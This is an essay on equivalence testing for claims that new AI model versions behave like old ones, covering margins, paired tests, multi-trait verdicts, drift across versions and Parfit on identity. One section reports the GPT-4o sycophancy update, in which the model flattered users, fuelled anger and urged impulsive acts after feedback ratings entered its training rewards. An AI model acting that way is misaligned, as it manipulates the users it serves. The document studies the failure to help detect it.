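*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* is an example of researchers accepting an unhelpful result from their own plan. Many endpoints return a model's probabilities for only the few most likely next words. The paper tests whether this cut-off affects *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The conditions differed in calibration error by at most 0.00006, so they were clearly equivalent under the margin of 0.02.

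The researchers also registered three harder comparisons on 198 science questions, with a margin of 0.015 on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. All three were inconclusive. With 198 questions, a paired test can pass at that margin only if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 0.13. The researchers could have reported all three as equivalent if they had been free to widen the margin after seeing the data, but they released the registered plan and a log of every departure from it.

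### Claims with no margin

Such plans seem to be rare where developers claim that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh collected every such claim in a fixed set of research papers, official model cards and vendors' documents. Of the 17 he found, 16 met his criteria. (The other rested on a quotation that turned out not to be in its source.)

None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used words alone, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model recovered. If the original scored 80%, a recovery of 99% means a loss of 0.8 points, and someone still has to decide whether that loss matters.

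None of the 16 released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, although three released them for other tasks. Without those results, an outsider can't run a paired test at any margin. Singh estimates that the results would take up only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

Most of these developers probably already had enough data for an informative equivalence test. Eleven of the claims came with enough information for Singh to estimate the sample they needed, and ten had enough items for a two-point margin. Those ten also had enough for a one-point margin, which requires four times as many, so the error in his formula doesn't affect them. The paper that introduced GPTQ had 1,838 items, fewer than the 2,010 Singh calculated it needed, or about 2,780 after correction. These requirements assume that the two models are equally accurate, and they rest on disagreement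 rates that Singh took from other models.

The remaining five claims were harder to check. Two of them are among the most cited results in the field, and their main evidence is a chart that readers can't extract numbers from.

Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 documents are too few to estimate how common the practice is. His rules also missed claims that developers implied but did not state. Of six model cards from one publisher, all with similar evidence, only three had the claim in a sentence. Two showed the two scores side by side, and one had the comparison only in a table cell.

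The audit did not cover *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model, but readers can check those for a margin too. If a card describes a new version as "comparable to" or "on par with" the old one, that could mean the difference is under half a point, it is under five points, or a small test found nothing significant. If the card gives only two averages and no interval, readers can't tell which.

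### Three claims with a margin

A stated margin makes a claim checkable, and checking can turn up problems. *Response drift across frontier large language models* describes all 28 pairs among its eight models as equivalent to within five points, on the strength of an unpaired test. It also prints every model's 62 question averages, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Llama and Qwen, 2.9 points apart, are one of the widest pairs:

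| Test | 90% interval for the difference | Within 5 points? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.6 to 5.1 points | No | No |
| Paired | 2.1 to 3.7 points | Yes | No |

The test the paper describes therefore fails for at least one of the 28 pairs. The confidence intervals printed for the individual models are wider than the question averages imply, and using these printed intervals gives an interval of −0.8 to +6.6 for the difference, which extends further past the margin. Pairing helps so much here because the same questions are hard for all eight models.

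The researchers probably ran a paired test but described a different one. The paper reports that 24 of the 28 pairs are equivalent under a stricter margin of three points. On the printed averages, an unpaired test could pass no more than half of them, while a paired test passes exactly 24, all except Llama against Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen and ChatGPT. If the researchers did run a paired test, their verdict at five points stands, but readers can check this only because they published the question averages.

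The margin is harder to defend than the arithmetic. The paper calls the margin prespecified but supports it with the gap between the eight models and the other two (Claude and Gemini), which is a result of the study. That gap is also smaller in places than the justification suggests, since the paper elsewhere reports it as 19 points for questions of professional knowledge.

The choice of pairs also came from the data. The eight models form a group only because their scores turned out to be close. Claude and Gemini differ by 2.4 points, which is less than the difference between Llama and Qwen, but their scores vary so much from question to question that a paired 90% interval would run from about −4 to +9, so they would have failed at five points. Anyone planning the test before the ratings came in would have had to cover all 45 pairs of models or give some other reason for choosing 28.

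*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* compares two ways of turning an administrator's written rules into contact-centre workflows. The first gives GPT-5.2 a single long prompt. The second uses GPT-5.3-chat, which does worse with that prompt, and adds a step that selects the relevant parts of the instructions and a program that assembles the final code. A judging model accepted 79.8% of the workflows from the first and 80.6% from the second. Over 635 rules, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to +3.6 points, which is within a margin of five points.

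The paper runs the test properly, pairing the results rule by rule. It describes the margin as prespecified and as "a strict operating tolerance", which doesn't explain why a business should accept a loss of four points. The verdict also depends heavily on the scorer. The same 635 rules have three other scores, which a program computes by comparing each workflow with the correct one:

| Measure | GPT-5.3-chat with added components | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
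|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the workflow | 80.6% | 79.8% | +0.8 |
| Right actions with the right settings | 82.8% | 86.1% | −3.3 |
| Conditions match exactly | 82.2% | 87.2% | −5.0 |
| Right set of actions | 92.6% | 98.4% | −5.8 |

With a five-point margin, the last two measures could not show equivalence at any sample size if these estimates held, because the estimates are at or beyond the margin. The second measure would pass only if its interval extended less than 1.7 points on either side, and the judge's interval extends 2.8.

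There are good reasons to prefer the judge. An exact match can penalise a workflow that is correct but arranged differently, and the judge agreed with the researchers' own blind verdicts on 91 of 100 workflows. The paper also limits its claim to the judge's score. But a developer who had already seen this table could pick whichever of the four measures gave the most favourable result, and readers can rule that out only if a dated plan named the measure beforehand.

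The paper also claims more than its test supports. The extended GPT-5.3-chat was 3.5 points worse than Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from −6.4 to −0.5. The paper describes this as near-parity and says the deficit is not statistically significant. Its discussion of costs then states that the system "matches the reasoning models' monolithic quality", although the test supported a match with only one of them, GPT-5.2.

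The interval also has a limited scope, because it comes from single runs and the rules come from templates in only seven families. When the researchers resampled whole families, the uncertainty in a single system's score rose to between 15 and 25 points either way. The difference between two systems probably varies less than that, but the interval of 2.8 points either side of the estimate applies only to more rules from the same seven families, not to any rule an administrator might write.

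*The Deterministic Horizon* has a much smaller sample. It tests whether encouraging a model to reason longer helps it solve puzzles that require many exact steps, comparing three runs that include the encouragement with three that don't. For GPT-4o, the encouragement raised accuracy from 28.3% to 29.1%. With so few runs, each one-sided test requires the difference to be at least 2.13 standard errors from the margin, instead of 1.645. The 90% interval calculated from the printed figures is about −2.2 to +3.8 points, which is still within the paper's margin of five points.

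So three runs can be enough for a valid verdict about the same set of puzzles, but the size of the margin is a problem. In another condition, the researchers told each model how many steps the best solution takes, and accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points across the 12 models. The paper counts these as gains, but a five-point margin would treat the smaller ones as no difference. Qwen-2.5-7B solves only 17.2% of the puzzles unaided, so for that model five points would be a relative improvement of nearly 30%. If the plan had tied the margin to the smallest gain worth having, this conflict would have been clear before anyone ran the models.

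### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

A researcher with no good reason for any margin can report the smallest one that the data support. At the 5% level, this is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero:

$$\Delta_{\min} = |d| + 1.645\,SE.$$

In the warmth example, the bound is 5.3 points with 500 responses per version, 1.6 with 9,000 and 0.84 with 100,000. Beside its verdicts, the workflow study gives bounds of 4 points for the comparison with GPT-5.2 and 7 for the comparison with Opus, both rounded up to whole points.

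If researchers repeated the study many times, the bound would fall below the true size of the difference in at most 5% of the repetitions. This guarantee holds even though the bound comes from the data, because nobody is claiming that a difference of that size is too small to matter. Publishing the bound also gives a developer a reason to collect more responses, since a larger sample usually lowers it.

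Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a bound of this kind to support a claim that language models lack an ability. He altered the internal activity of eight models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked this in runs he had not altered. His measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a stronger report of change than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 paired trials the result was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the effect below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara presents this as an improvement on reporting a non-significant difference, because readers can see how large an effect the data still allow. The p-value was below 0.0001, so the data would support an even smaller bound at the usual 5% level.

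A bound this tight needs checking. If the models had answered yes or no like coin tosses, 11,216 pairs would have given an interval about 0.55 points wide on each side, so the answers must have rarely differed between altered and unaltered runs. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. A measure that never changes will produce a very small bound whatever it is used to compare. For example, a grader that gives every response the same score, as the new Mistral judge nearly did, would make any two versions look identical.

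Ferrara guarded against this with a *positive control*, a case where the effect is known to exist. He trained one model to report such alterations, and the same procedure then separated altered from unaltered runs almost perfectly. A developer can do the same by checking that the grader detects the difference between the old version and a copy instructed to be brisk, and the plan should include this check.

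His bound also covers only one kind of answer. Qwen's yes-or-no answer never changed, but its confidence in that answer did, and that confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.647. Two versions could likewise produce nearly the same share of warm replies but differ in how warm those replies are.

Every dataset produces a bound, so a bound alone doesn't show that two versions behave alike. From the 500 responses per version, we can say that "the versions are equivalent to within 5.3 points", but this only restates the interval. To conclude that the versions are equivalent, someone has to compare the bound with the smallest difference that matters, which can't be derived from the bound itself.

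Some bounds are easy to compare with a margin. For yes-or-no answers, an AUROC 0.15 points above chance means that a model reports a change in three more runs per thousand when there has been one than when there has not. That signal is too weak for monitoring, so the bound is below any margin that someone interested in monitoring would propose. A bound of 5.3 points of warmth is much less conclusive, because it is just above the cautious margin from the invented rating study and far above the two points that the safety auditor would allow.

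### Margins set afterwards

Many developers will have their data before anyone has thought about a margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2021) consider researchers in this position in *What to Make of Equivalence Testing with a Post-Specified Margin?*, using hypothetical cases and real clinical trials. They acknowledge that setting a margin in advance is difficult, because the test has little power if the margin is too small, and a claim of equivalence is meaningless if it is too large. They also note that it is unclear how much choosing the margin after seeing the data biases the result.

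The error rate becomes unreliable when the results influence the margin, so a margin set later can be defensible if they did not influence it. Suppose a developer has stored responses from two versions, and a separate team then runs a rating study to find out which differences in warmth people notice. If that team has not seen the comparison, its margin is as good as one written down beforehand. Readers can likewise apply their own tolerance to a published interval. A company that decided last year to accept a difference of no more than two points can use that limit on this year's data.

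Outsiders can't check what the people who chose the margin knew when they chose it. Someone who has seen an interval of −1 to +3 will tend to find the arguments for a four-point margin more persuasive than the arguments for a two-point margin, even with no intention to cheat. A rating study doesn't prevent this, because a developer who has seen the comparison can still set the margin by choosing what share of people may notice a change.

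Reporting the result at several margins, as the response-drift study did with three, five and seven points, helps a little because readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin. But they still need a reason to prefer one margin, and researchers can still base their main conclusion on whichever margin passes.

A developer who has already seen a first set of responses can treat it as a pilot, using it to estimate the variation and plan the sample, and set the margin on other grounds. The developer then collects new responses from both versions and bases the verdict on those alone. This is rarely possible in medicine, where a second trial may take years. For language models, collecting 9,000 responses per version is cheap, but the old version must still be running.

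## Many traits at once and long chains of versions

If two versions pass an equivalence test for warmth, the developer can say that they are about equally warm. To say that the model has kept its character, the developer needs the same result for candour, readiness to refuse and every other trait that makes up that character. If the model has been replaced several times, the current version must also be equivalent to the one people first got to know.

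### One verdict for twenty traits

Suppose the list has 20 traits, each with its own margin, and the developer will claim the two versions behave alike only if all 20 traits pass a TOST at the 5% level. The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, for the same reason that each half of TOST can use the full 5%. If at least one trait, say candour, has changed by its margin or more, the developer will make a false claim only if candour passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

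A correction becomes necessary if the developer will publish whichever traits pass instead of requiring all 20 to pass. Suppose 17 pass and the developer lists them as unchanged, making a separate claim about each. If all 20 traits had really moved by exactly their margins, and the traits were independent, the chance of at least one false entry would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20, so that each trait is tested at 0.25%, brings this chance below 5%. Statisticians call this a *Bonferroni correction*.

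Drug companies face the same choice when they want to show that a new drug is no less effective than an old one and also has fewer side effects. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, recommend testing each aim at 5% and state that the overall error rate stays at 5%. That is correct if the company will claim both results or neither. If it will claim whichever result it can show, the risk of a false claim can approach 10%. In its 2025 draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks for a multiple-testing procedure whenever a company will draw conclusions from several objectives.

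Findeis and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction to decide which of their 40 traits distinguish a model from others, because a single significant trait counts as a finding. But a developer can't use such a table as evidence that two versions behave alike. The correction makes a change in any one trait harder to detect as more traits are added, so a long list can make a changed version look unchanged. A joint equivalence verdict instead becomes harder to pass with each added trait. This gives the developer a reason to keep the list short, so the list belongs in the plan the developer writes before seeing the data.

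Requiring a version to pass every test reduces overall power. If each of 20 independent tests has 80% power, a version that hasn't changed at all passes all of them with probability $0.8^{20}$, about 1%. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed for 80% overall power, if every trait has the same 30% rate and two-point margin as warmth in the earlier examples.

| Traits | Chance that an unchanged version passes all, at 80% power each | Power each test needs for 80% overall | Responses per version |
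|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 9,000 |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 14,100 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.9% | 18,400 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.4% | 20,500 |

Testing 20 traits therefore takes only about twice the sample needed for one. A grader can also score the same responses for every trait, as long as the prompts give each trait a chance to appear, so the total is 18,400 responses per version rather than 20 times that. Correlation between traits also helps, because tests of related traits tend to pass or fail together. For example, friendlier replies are often more empathetic.

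These figures are still optimistic, because they assume that all 20 true differences are exactly zero. With 18,400 responses per version, a trait with a true difference of one point, half its margin, passes only 67% of the time. One such trait cuts the chance that all 20 traits pass from 80% to about 54%.

### A single overall distance

Combining the 20 differences into one number and testing that would avoid this problem, but it can hide a large change in one trait. If readiness to refuse falls by 20 points and the other 19 traits stay the same, the average change is one point, which is inside a two-point margin. Squaring the changes, averaging them and taking the square root gives large changes more weight, but one trait could still move by 8 points while the others stayed the same, and the result would be 1.8, also inside the margin.

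An overall distance is useful for detecting a change spread thinly over many traits. Suppose each of 20 independent traits shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, which Cohen called small. Someone who saw a reply's score on one trait could correctly guess which version wrote it at most 54% of the time. With all 20 scores, the combined distance is $0.2\sqrt{20} = 0.89$ standard deviations, and the best guess is right 67% of the time. Users who respond to the general impression of a reply might notice such a change even though every trait passed its equivalence test. The developer can guard against this by requiring the overall distance to pass as a 21st condition, again without correcting for multiple tests.

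### Traits that nobody measured

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had gone through:

- Tests on stored prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
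- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Safety tests looked mostly at harm that a malicious user might do.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet use that work. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

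A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the model's training rewards, so OpenAI was checking the new version partly against a measure that training had pushed upwards. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings also weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's earlier post, attributes the problem as well to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

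According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. A developer who tests each change separately therefore also has to test the finished version.

An equivalence test could have caught the shift if someone had put sycophancy on the list, though OpenAI gives no figures that would show how strict the margin needed to be. The company has since added sycophancy to its release tests and says that it will block a launch over personality problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. But according to Findeis and colleagues, flawed personality training later made OpenAI's models bring up goblins far too often, a fault that hardly anyone would have thought to list in advance.

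There are unlimited possible traits, so any list leaves some out. Findeis and colleagues' software can also search for new traits by comparing two models' replies and proposing descriptions of the differences. A developer who uses such a search should test its proposals on fresh replies, because some of the differences in the first batch may be due to chance. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the two models behave alike. If a quirk appears in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

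Nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all traits, so results for the listed traits can't support a statistical claim about the unlisted ones. If 20 randomly chosen traits had all stayed the same, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all traits had changed. Findeis and colleagues built their list largely from traits that researchers and users had already noticed in existing models, which is sensible but leaves out any trait that first appears in a new version. A joint verdict therefore supports a claim about the 20 traits, and about the model's character only to the extent that those traits make up that character.

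### Small steps in the same direction

OpenAI says that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Users saw the same model name throughout.

Suppose a model goes through five replacements, and each new version gives warm replies 1.5 points more often than the last. Each replacement is inside a two-point margin, so with large enough samples each one passes. The share of warm replies has meanwhile risen from 30% to 37.5%. Being within a margin is not *transitive*. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, it doesn't follow that A is equivalent to C. After $k$ replacements, the tests guarantee only that the total difference is below

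$$k\,\Delta,$$

which is ten points here. In the invented rating study, 10% of people noticed a change of 7 points, so more than that would notice the difference between the first version and the last if they saw both.

The last version can end up outside the margin even if the steps don't all go the same way. If each of the five steps moved warmth up or down by 1.5 points at random, the last version would be outside the margin in 12 of the 32 equally likely sequences. A steady drift in one direction is worse, and training can produce one. OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, so a developer who trains version after version on such feedback may push them all the same way.

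Small samples give some accidental protection against drift. With 9,000 responses per version, a true change of 1.5 points passes the equivalence test only 18% of the time, and five such changes would almost never all pass. With 400,000 responses, each change passes more than 99% of the time. A larger evaluation budget therefore makes it easier for a developer to certify every step of a long drift.

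### Biocreep

Medical statisticians call this problem *biocreep*. A non-inferiority trial allows a new drug to be slightly worse than the drug it is compared with. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case where a new drug passes even though the data show that it is worse than the old one, because the loss is inside the margin. If each drug that passes this way becomes the comparison for the next, the latest drug may eventually be no better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard.

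Medical devices are the closest parallel to model versions, because manufacturers also release them in generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of biocreep when researchers test new stents or heart valves only against the previous generation.

To estimate how often this would happen in practice, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and then ten non-inferiority trials. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. The table gives their results for small trials in which new drugs were, on average, somewhat weaker than the first one. An "ineffective" drug is at best barely better than a placebo, and a "harmful" one is worse than a placebo.

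| Assumption | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0% | 0% |
| The share of patients who respond to any of the drugs falls steadily | 0% | 0% |
| The same, and new drugs tend to be slightly weaker than the current standard | 23% | 13% |

In less favourable settings, where new drugs were much weaker on average, the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug reached 6% under the first assumption and 16% under the second. Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that biocreep is rare unless a drug's effect changes from one trial to the next.

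That conclusion is less reassuring for model versions than it sounds. In the first two rows, each new drug comes from the same pool whatever the current standard is, so only in the third row does a weak standard make its successor weaker. OpenAI describes its GPT-4o updates as adjustments to an existing training process, which is closer to the third row. The simulated researchers also usually compared a new drug with the approved drug with the highest estimated effect, a safeguard that is missing when a developer always compares with the previous version.

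### A fixed reference version

D'Agostino and colleagues consider biocreep easy to prevent, because researchers can always compare a new drug with the best existing one. A developer can do the same for traits where one direction is better, for instance by comparing each new version's rate of deception with that of the most honest version so far. The developer should measure that earlier version again alongside the new one, since the best of several past scores is probably partly due to luck.

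There is no best version for warmth or formality, so the developer can instead choose one *reference version* and compare every later version with it. In the example, the first replacement is 1.5 points from the reference and passes, while the second is 3 points away and should fail. Any two versions that are truly within two points of the reference are within four points of each other, however many releases lie between them. *A victim of its own progress* recommends something similar for migraine drugs. It suggests basing the margin at least partly on the reference drug's own trials against a placebo, not just on an estimate from a later comparison with another drug.

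A stored score for the reference will go out of date as users' prompts and the grading model change over the years. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they rely on the *constancy assumption*, which is that a drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. A developer can avoid relying on such an assumption by running the reference and the new version on the same prompts with the same grader. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which concerns how long a treatment needs to last, avoids biocreep by testing all the durations in one trial. A developer could similarly run every surviving version side by side. Both approaches require keeping old versions in working order, which costs money.

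A fixed reference can also cause improved versions to fail. Suppose users found the original version evasive, and the developer deliberately makes its successor 10 points more candid. The successor fails the equivalence test, and so will every later version that keeps the improvement. The verdict is correct, since candour has changed, but it soon stops being informative. A version can even fail because it fixes a fault in the reference. If OpenAI had adopted the sycophantic version of GPT-4o as its reference, the repaired model would have failed for being less sycophantic.

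Where more of a trait is plainly better, a one-sided non-inferiority test against the reference solves this. Otherwise the developer can announce the change, say how large it is and adopt a new reference for that trait. This has to be rare, because a developer who updates the reference with every release is again comparing each version with its predecessor. The total distance from the original is therefore still worth publishing.

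### Connectedness and continuity

The reference shows how far a model has moved, but not whether it still has the same character. Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers his first campaign as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. If being the same person as someone earlier meant remembering what that person did, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy.

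Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), dealt with such cases by separating two relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought that nobody could plausibly say exactly how much is enough. He suggested that it is *strong* if the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy, even if few direct links between them remain, because each day of his life was strongly connected to the next.

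The tests in this section correspond to these two relations. A version that passes a test against the reference is connected to it, in the limited sense that its traits have stayed nearly the same. If each version in a chain passes against the one before it, the last version is continuous with the first, even if it would fail a direct comparison with it.

The parallel is loose, partly because trait scores cover only one kind of connection and leave out memories and intentions. Parfit also required a causal link between the earlier and later states, although he thought almost any cause would do, while an equivalence test requires no such link. The eight models in the response-drift study were close enough to pass as equivalent on its measure, but nobody would say that one company's model had survived as another's.

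Parfit's threshold is also hard to apply to model versions. If a developer required only half of 20 traits to stay within their margins at each replacement, one replacement could change ten traits and the next could change the other ten. The joint verdict is much stricter because it requires all 20 to stay within their margins. Counting traits also gives formality as much weight as honesty, although people seem to care more about moral traits when they judge identity. Parfit could base his threshold on what is normal in a day of human life, but language models have no normal amount of change between versions. A developer who used the average change across a model's past replacements as the norm would allow the largest changes to the models that had already changed the most.

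### Does a chain of small changes preserve what matters?

One view is that it is enough for each version to behave like the one before it. People change a great deal between 20 and 60, but their friends usually still see them as the same person. A sudden change would trouble those friends. Users of a model can likewise adjust to each small change, so no single release upsets their expectations. On this view, requiring a model to match the original from years ago is stricter than what we expect of people, and it would rule out improvement as well as decline.

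The opposite answer is that people rely on the traits themselves, so a gradual loss matters as much as a sudden one. Someone who chose a model for its candour has lost it whether it vanished in one release or in ten. For harmful traits this seems clearly right, because a given rate of deception harms as many people after a gradual rise as after a sudden one. Requiring continuity also rules out very little. If each replacement added 1.5 percentage points, 34 of them would take a model from 30% warm replies to more than 80%, and each version would pass when compared with the one before it.

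Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. In one of his examples, a young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man she married as gone. He could change so gradually that no single day separates him from the older man who asks for the land back. His wife would still have to decide which of them to listen to, and she couldn't settle that from the continuity between them.

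Defenders of continuity can reply that the cause of the changes matters. A person who gives up an ideal after thinking it over differs from one who is worn down by flattery, and a model whose developer corrects a known fault differs from one that drifts because users reward agreement. The distinction is reasonable and explains why some long chains seem like growth and others like loss. But two chains with different causes can produce identical scores, so the developer would need records of why each change was made to support the distinction.

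The better answer for a user depends on what they rely on. A company that approved a model after a safety review needs connectedness to the version it reviewed. Someone who talks to the model every day may care more that no single release feels like a break, while someone who returns after two years will encounter the full 7.5-point change at once. A developer can serve all of them by testing each new version against both its predecessor and the reference. This measures the latest change and the total change from the reference, each with an interval. The results can show that candour has fallen by 3 points a year, or that 14 of the original 20 traits are still within their margins. Whether 14 is enough for the model to count as the same character depends on which six traits have changed and why people wanted the character to last.
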